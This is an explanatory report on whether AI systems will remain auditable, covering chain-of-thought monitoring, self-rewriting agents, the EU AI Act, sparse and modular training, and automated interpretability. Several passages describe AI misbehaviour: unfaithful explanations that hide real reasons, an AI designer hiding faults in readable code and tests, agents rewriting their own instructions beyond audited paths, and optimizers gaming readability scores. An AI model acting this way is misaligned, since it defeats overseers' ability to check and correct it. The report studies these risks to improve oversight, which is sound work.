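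UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that if models come to reason in vectors instead of text, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear. The experts disagreed about whether this will happen, and about whether watching and restricting what models do would be enough to prevent harm. An overseer who sees only actions can recognize an agent deleting a database, but may not recognize one choosing a worse supplier for a bad reason. Tools that read a model's internal activity could help, but Taylor and colleagues consider them too immature to make up for the loss.

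Taylor thinks oversight is "pretty decent" at present and that overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad. Since the forecast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported new difficulties monitoring their latest models' reasoning, according to Davies and Bearman. So part of the predicted decline has begun, though no one has confirmed a switch to reasoning in vectors.

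### Systems that assemble themselves at run time

Even if every message stays in text, an auditor may not know which parts of a system will be connected. In ordinary software, programmers write down which component calls which, so an auditor can map the connections before the program runs. *Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang and Qu, 2026) describes agent systems whose connections form while they run. An agent reads a request, decides from its meaning which tools or other agents to use, and agrees with them in plain language on what each will do.

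At every step, the system assembles a *view*, the selection of instructions, memories and documents given to the model. The same agent can behave differently on the same request if its view is different. The system can also rewrite its own instructions, because they are stored as files. One file may serve as a specification for one task and as the working procedure for another, so the boundary between the two can shift.

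Suppose a travel company's agent has 20 tools and makes five tool calls to handle a refund. It could choose from 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences. An auditor might check the ten most common ones on Monday. If the agent found a quicker way to issue refunds on Tuesday and saved it in its instructions, most refunds might follow an unchecked sequence by Wednesday. Every tool and file could still be readable, but the audit would no longer cover how the system handles most refunds.

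An investigator could still reconstruct what happened if the company logged every view, request and output. Zhang and Qu define a running agent as the record of these three things over time. Such a record is more complete than the account most people could give of their own decisions. But it exists only after the agent has acted, so it helps investigators more than it helps those who must approve the system beforehand. Zhang and Qu propose ways to make the connections more predictable, mainly so that larger teams of agents work reliably.

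### Readable to people or to machines?

A system that people can't read may still be readable to other AI systems. In OpenAI's agent-built product, the code only has to be clear to future agents, and human review is optional. An AI designer might therefore build a modular, well-documented system that is clear only to other AI systems.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) deliberately optimized for machine readers. They had coding agents invent methods for making predictions from tables of data, such as predicting a house's price from its size and age. Each method had to print a description of the model it fitted. Using only this description, GPT-4o answered questions such as "What does the model predict for these values?" or "Which input matters most?" The readability score was the share of correct answers. The agents tried to improve both this score and the accuracy of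 the predictions.

| Method | Prediction rank (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Readability to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| The agents' HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| The agents' TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 |

HingeEBM predicted almost as well as the neural network and was slightly more readable to GPT-4o than ordinary linear regression, which scored 0.69 for readability but was much worse at prediction. The readability scores come from 157 questions that the agents hadn't seen while they worked. When other AI agents used the new methods to analyse data, their work scored 8% to 73% higher than when they used standard tools.

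These results show that a search can improve readability if readability is part of its score. But no people took the tests. Singh and colleagues based their questions on earlier experiments with human readers, and the descriptions are text, so people could probably follow some of them. A description with forty rules and six decimal places might still be much easier for GPT-4o to follow than for a busy analyst. The tests also include a limited set of questions, so a description could score well and still leave out something the model rarely does.

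Machine readers can read all of a system's code and messages without getting tired, while a person can only sample them. AI systems now write code much faster than people can review it, so it would be hard to manage without machine readers. But people then have to trust the reader, which may share the faults of the system it examines.

Human oversight is easier when AI agents communicate in text, even if machines do nearly all the reading. An AI reviewer that goes through a million messages and flags one can show that message to a person, who can judge whether the flag was justified. If the agents exchanged vectors, the person would see only the reviewer's translation and would need another way to check it.

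People also need enough skill to judge what the machine shows them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that this skill fades when AI takes over the work that maintains it. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. People tend to trust a system that is usually right. In flight-simulator studies the article cites, professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time in some scenarios where the automation was wrong, even though they had the information they needed to notice.

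The pilots' errors are evidence that people trust machines too much, but not that they lose skills over the years. The article supports that second claim mostly with argument. Losing a skill also isn't always dangerous. Few programmers can still read the machine code that compilers produce, yet people can still oversee software. Programmers don't need that skill because a programming language has precise rules and compilers rarely break them. People can safely forget how a part works if it has a dependable interface. They need their own expertise most where no such interface exists, such as when they judge whether a contract or a safety argument is good.

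### What the law requires developers to show

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on what outsiders can ask to see. It classes AI for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must prepare technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, main design choices, data, testing and human oversight, and explains "how software components build on or feed into each other". The system must also keep automatic logs, and Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and stop it.

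These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They have to document the architecture, the number of weights, the training process and the data, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation. The Office could therefore find out whether a model on the EU market uses looping, even if the developer won't tell the public.

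Access to high-risk systems is narrower than these requirements suggest. Most providers check their own compliance, so a system can be sold before any outside auditor sees its documentation. Authorities can demand the documentation later, but they can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough.

The duty to explain how components fit together assumes that a system has meaningful components. For a single trained network, a provider could draw one box with an input and an output. The drawing would be accurate, but it would give an auditor almost no information about how the system works.

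Documentation written before a sale also depends on the system's structure staying roughly the same. The Act allows for systems that keep learning, and a provider can describe planned changes in advance so that they don't trigger a new assessment. This works much better for a spam filter that updates its word list every night than for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because nobody can list the agent's changes beforehand. TRENDS Group, a think tank, points out that the Act also devotes a whole chapter to monitoring products after they go on sale and reporting serious incidents. But nothing in it requires a model to reason or store its memories in text.

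Article 14 depends more on a competent person overseeing the system than on the system having parts. The Act requires overseers to stay alert to the danger of trusting a machine too readily. The EU's data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and regulators expect any human reviewer to have the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine. According to the World Economic Forum article, a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they will recognize when they should.

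Developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish about how readable their models' reasoning is. Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information, including whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitors. Each kind had been published by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the three had published all five. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

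## Can AI designers be made to build auditable systems?

Disclosure rules can reveal only the structure a system already has. Developers could also encourage AI designers to create more structure by rewarding it during training, including it in the score that a search maximizes, or rejecting code that breaks structural rules. Researchers have tried all three. The cheapest methods add a few per cent to the cost of a system, and the most expensive multiply it by hundreds.

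### Charging for long connections

A penalty on connections made the evolved retina networks modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied a similar penalty to networks that learn in the usual way, by gradient descent. In their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, every neuron has a position on a flat sheet, with one row per layer, and training minimizes this quantity:

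loss = prediction error + λ × [ Σ (length × |weight|) + Σ (gap × |bias|) ]

Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. The first sum adds up the length of each connection multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The second sum does the same for the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their inputs, and treats each one as a connection that spans the gap between two rows. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes wiring. If λ is 0.001, a weight of 2 on a connection of length 3 adds 0.006 to the loss, so keeping the connection lowers the loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that.

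This penalty is the same for two weights of 0.5 as for one weight of 1, and larger if the second neuron is further away. Splitting a signal between two neurons therefore doesn't lower it, whereas it would lower the common penalty on squared weights.

Gradient descent can still leave a neuron at the wrong end of its row, so the program periodically swaps two neurons in the same row, along with all their connections, if that shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

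When the researchers trained one network on two unrelated formulas, it separated into two parts that were visible in a drawing of its connections. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three sets of formulas, the error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11 but stayed small.

Visible modules aren't always independent, though. A network that learned to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours formed three parallel modules that seemed to vote on the answer, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. All the tasks were small enough to run on a laptop, so these results are weak evidence of what would be lost by making a large language model modular.

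### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a more drastic approach, setting all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero after every training step. They removed few weights at first and more as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily be used for many unrelated tasks.

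The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected components, that could still do the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it used nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later component copied the answer forward.

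Another circuit determined how many brackets should close a list, partly by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. It did, and such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure before anyone has seen it is much better evidence of understanding a circuit than drawing a tidy diagram of it.

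Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, reports that it is still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The OpenAI team has also trained sparse copies of ordinary models, so that researchers can study a behaviour in the copy and then edit it in the original. This worked in two simple tests, though less well in the second.

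Sparsity also makes individual weights easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short program describing when a given weight matters, then tested the description on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. That is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable short description.

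A less drastic option is to leave most of the network alone and make its last step readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. Before it chooses a word, the model has to express its preference as a sum of contributions from a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, some unnamed ones and a remainder. The score for "Paris" might be:

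2.0 (French cities) + 0.7 (travel) + 0.5 (unnamed concepts) + 0.3 (remainder) = 3.5

An overseer can read or cancel each concept's contribution. The extra module contains 4% of the model's weights, and its overhead didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the module comes after the main body of the network, so an auditor can see from the sum which concepts the final step used, but not how the model arrived at them.

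### Confining an ability to one place

If auditors are worried about one dangerous ability, developers could make that ability separable and leave the rest of the network as it is. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by letting developers choose which parts of the network each training example can change. The researchers confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its running total. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became linked to the same number, although nobody had routed them there.

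Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version to make knowledge of biology removable. They reserved some of the weights for biology and trained on Wikipedia with three rules:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly isn't biology passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
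- Text with an uncertain label can change any weight.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because biology text wrongly placed in the third group still mostly changes the reserved weights, much as "Oregon" followed "California".

Armstrong and colleagues found no group of neurons they could remove from ordinary models to delete knowledge of biology, so this training created a boundary that ordinary training doesn't. It slowed learning of everything else by only 6%. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, the same number as a model trained from the start without text on biology and related subjects. After a standard method for erasing knowledge from trained models, relearning took only 13 million tokens.

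The model had just 254 million weights. In tests on even smaller models, less knowledge leaked out of the reserved weights as model size increased, which is encouraging. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to mixture-of-experts models by moving hazardous knowledge into designated experts that the developer can remove. Either method gives the auditor one good boundary around a subject that somebody chose in advance, but any ability that nobody labeled stays mixed in with the rest of the model.

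### Adding readability to the score

An automated search for architectures will favour readable designs if its score includes readability. ASI-Arch's AI judge rewarded elegant code, but a search can also measure the trained network itself. In *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021) searched for image classifiers with both high accuracy and high "introspectability". They calculated introspectability by averaging the network's internal activity over all the pictures of each class, such as cats or lorries, and measuring how much these averages differed between classes.

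| CIFAR-10 image test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and introspectability |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| Median accuracy | 84.3% | 74.6% |
| Best introspectability | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Median introspectability | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The best accuracy hardly changed, but the median accuracy fell sharply. A developer uses only one design, so the lower median may not matter. But the most accurate design may not be the most introspectable, and the table doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would give up for a given gain in introspectability.

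A high score also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the network. A search with enough freedom could raise the score by adding neurons that just repeat the final answer. Activity for cats and lorries would then look very different, but nobody would know any more about how the network tells them apart. Any measure of readability only approximates what the auditor wants, and a strong optimizer will find ways to raise the score without making the network easier to understand.

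This has already happened with written explanations. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model was trained to get high scores from a *reward model*, an AI that rates answers. On one set of questions, the share of explanations that misrepresented how the model had reached its answer rose from 13.7% to 20.8%. Giving the reward model evidence about what had influenced the answer reduced the problem.

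Scoring faithfulness directly might not solve the problem. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that a model could learn to give faithful explanations except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. It would score high on average but give unfaithful explanations in the cases auditors care about most.

When Singh and colleagues had agents design prediction methods that GPT-4o could read, they told the agents not to write the answers to the readability tests into a method's description. They also took the final scores from hidden tests, where memorized answers are useless. Hidden tests don't help, though, if they miss the same problems as the visible ones.

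### Rules and specifications for software

Structural rules are easier to enforce in ordinary software, because a program can check many of them exactly, as in OpenAI's agent-built product. It can read the import statements, which show what code each file uses from other files. The check takes seconds and works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Somebody still has to tell the agent which structure to build. In an August 2026 experiment reported in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo asked six models to build a task-tracking program with seven components. The services had to exchange information through a shared noticeboard and could never call each other directly. Canedo described this architecture in five formats, including ordinary prose, diagrams with numbered rules, and "contracts" written as TypeScript code. Each model built the program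 three times from each format, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results out of 10.

| Model | Prose | TypeScript contracts | Gap between best and worst of the five formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.42 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.08 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 4.50 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.67 | 1.08 |

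The strongest model did equally well with every format. Weaker ones usually did better with a structured specification, although with three attempts per format, chance could explain much of the difference. The clearest effect was on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implemented a third of the required functions from prose and all of them from the contracts. Sonnet used 6% to 145% more tokens with structured formats, without better results.

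Canedo also gave Sonnet the same list of features but no architecture. The programs worked, but none of the three had a noticeboard, and the average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. Much of that drop was unavoidable because the judge marked the programs against rules the agent had never received. The score for code quality, which depends less on those rules, fell from 9.00 to 7.33. At least with this model, people have to ask for a good structure.

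An automatic checker found no forbidden imports in the three unguided programs and rated them 96.8% compliant, but the judge gave them 3 out of 10 for following the rules. In the main experiment, the judge gave 5 or less to 11 programs in which the checker found no violations. Some of these programs passed one service to another while running, which creates a dependency without an import statement. The judge made mistakes too, and once gave full marks to a program with a forbidden import. An auditor needs both kinds of check, and rules about what components may do while they run.

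Rules seem to work better when the agent can test its own code against them. Canedo cites a project called CodeSpec, in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when they received the architecture as runnable checks and 43.8% when they received it as text.

### Cheap labour for neglected work

AI designers might make systems easier to audit than human teams do. Programmers often know that a component needs reorganizing but put it off because customers are waiting for new features. Documentation goes out of date for the same reason. When an agent can do an afternoon's worth of this work for a few dollars, a company has less reason to put it off. OpenAI's team already gives agents this kind of work.

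Cheap labour could change interpretability even more. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day explaining each circuit by hand, and those circuits performed very simple tasks. At that rate, 10,000 circuits would take one person 40 working years. A thousand agents working at the same speed could finish in two weeks and repeat the work whenever the model changed. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 show that agents can do an enormous amount of careful, tedious work when a program can check every step.

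Most interpretability work has no such checker, so the argument depends on whether agents' explanations of networks are correct and whether anyone can tell.

### How well does automated interpretability work?

Agents can already produce plausible explanations of a model's parts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it on new prompts, and revises it up to four times. In one case, the system first proposed that a feature responded to talk about technology and troubleshooting, then added that the text had to be in informal French.

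A revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence that revision helps than they seem, because four revisions and the original make five candidates, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. Examples like the French one are better evidence.

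Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with published human ones for six circuits, and the agent seemed competitive. But it did no better than a single request to the same model with a fixed set of experimental results. The model, Claude Opus 4.1, had also memorized at least one of the published studies and could list the circuit's components without running any experiments. For another circuit, it guessed something close to the published answer. When the researchers scrambled the experimental results, performance on the memorized circuit held up until the data were more than 70% noise, then fell sharply. So the agent used the evidence, but a match with the published answer is a poor measure of how well the agent would explain a new model.

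They therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. On the five circuits they tested this way, the agent's groupings were better on average than random ones but worse than the human experts'.

Explanations of a model's decisions matter most when the model misleads people about its reasons. *Pando* (2026) tests how well an interpretability agent can work out how a model makes decisions when the model gives no explanation or a false one. Claude Code spent about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the agent, and tried 78 versions. The best was 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than an existing method, a gain mostly within the margin of error, and 3 to 5 points better on a second measure. *Pando* suggests that larger gains may require substantially new methods. Cheap AI labour can apply existing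 tools to far more components, but these results give little reason to think that it will soon produce much better tools.

### Many bounded services

In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than one general agent. Each service would have a defined task, a limited budget and a deadline. One might translate documents and another design circuits. AI development would itself be split among services, with one proposing architectures, a second training them and a third testing the results.

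Drexler accepted that the inside of each service might be opaque, but people would still know what data it had received and what it was allowed to produce, and they could compare its answers with those of independent services. This approach puts modularity in the software around the weights, where it is much easier to achieve than in the weights themselves.

One objection is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems limited to giving advice would lose out to agents that act, because agents are more useful and can choose what to learn from. Developments since then partly support this. Companies use the same general models for translation, coding and research, and give them increasing freedom to act. But they use permissions and isolated environments to limit what a particular agent can access, so a weaker version of Drexler's boundaries has survived.

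Another objection is that services that are safe individually can produce bad results together, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did. Under Drexler's proposal, somebody would therefore have to audit the connections between services as well as the services themselves.

### Replacing networks with verified code

*Provably safe systems*, a 2023 paper, goes further. Max Tegmark, one of the researchers behind brain-inspired modular training, and Steve Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover how to do a task and then discarding the networks. An AI would extract what the networks had learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. People would have to trust only the specification and a small proof checker. Critical hardware would run only code that came with a valid proof.

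Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested the extraction step in 2024. Their program converted small trained networks into Python code and succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. Short programs exist for these tasks, which included adding binary numbers. There may be no short program for recognizing a face or judging whether a paragraph is sarcastic, in which case the extracted code could be as long and obscure as the weights it replaced.

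Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world and not to the world itself. Someone can prove that a drone's software keeps it ten metres from every building on the map, but not that the map is up to date. An equally serious problem is that most of what people want from AI has no precise specification.

A third objection, that proofs take too much labour, has become much weaker now that agents write millions of lines of checked proof in a few weeks. The proposal therefore looks most practical for small components with precisely defined jobs, such as a program that decides which files an agent may open. Verifying that program would reliably limit what the agent can do, though it wouldn't make the agent's weights any easier to understand.

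### Who would pay for auditability?

Competition could keep companies from using any of these remedies that makes a system worse or slower to build. If one company accepts that drawback to make its system auditable, a competitor can skip the remedy and get ahead. Customers rarely see the inside of a model, so they have little reason to pay more for one that is easier to audit.

The strength of this argument depends on how much auditability adds to the cost of training. If the computing power available to a developer grows fourfold each year, a method that adds 6% to the cost, like the one that made biology knowledge removable, delays the developer by about two weeks. A method that multiplies the cost by 100 causes a delay of more than three years, and one that multiplies it by 1,000 causes a delay of about five years. A government or a large customer could plausibly insist on a two-week delay,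 especially if the rule applied to every competitor, but no company would voluntarily accept a delay of five years.

Some structure may even improve performance. *CORTEX* (2026) describes training that sorts an ordinary model's weights into shared and specialized groups, and reports that the resulting models predicted text better than before. OpenAI's team found that strict software layers helped its agents work faster. The competition argument applies mainly to the weights, where the clearest structure is also the most expensive.

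A system can also lose its modular structure without anybody deciding to give it up. An AI designer might find fifty shortcuts across module boundaries, each making the system 1% faster. No single shortcut looks important, but together they make the system 64% faster and leave hardly any boundaries. A rule that rejects every breach would prevent this, but the developer would have to keep enforcing it as the possible gain from dropping it grew.

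### When the structure is only apparent

Even a company that pays for auditability may not get it, because people can mistake a clear explanation of a system for an accurate one. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated OpenAI's experiment and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used the method to look for a circuit for a nonsensical task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten.

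The model hadn't learned the nonsense task. The method switches off parts of the network until the rest does what the researcher wants, and a large network has enough parts that the method can assemble a mechanism the model never used. In another test, the full model answered a new kind of question correctly 81% of the time, while many of the circuits that were supposed to explain its behavior almost never answered correctly. Drori attributes these failures to the method used to find circuits, not to sparse training itself, so a better method might still confirm OpenAI's results.

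Other tools have similar problems. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a common tool for circuit tracing can replace a calculation that takes several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. The resulting explanation predicts the right output but doesn't show how the network computed it. To catch this, auditors have to test an explanation on cases its author didn't choose, or change a component and check whether the effect matches the explanation's prediction.

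These are honest mistakes, but a designer with bad aims could produce the same effect on purpose. In the Underhanded C Contest, which ran on and off from 2005 to 2015, people competed to write clean, readable programs that secretly misbehaved. In the last contest, entrants wrote software to compare radiation measurements during a nuclear disarmament inspection. The fault in the winning entry was in the interface between two files that each looked correct. They used different amounts of memory for the same number, so one misread the data it received from the other.

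A capable AI could presumably hide faults at least as well as a human programmer. It could also write the documentation and the tests, and it would know which parts an auditor was likely to check. Instructions to write readable code don't help much, because the AI can follow them everywhere except in the code that hides a fault.

Developers can rely less on the designer's honesty if they accept only designs whose boundaries an independent program can confirm. A stricter type check would have caught the mismatch in the winning entry. But no program can yet confirm that a group of trained weights performs its labeled function and nothing else.
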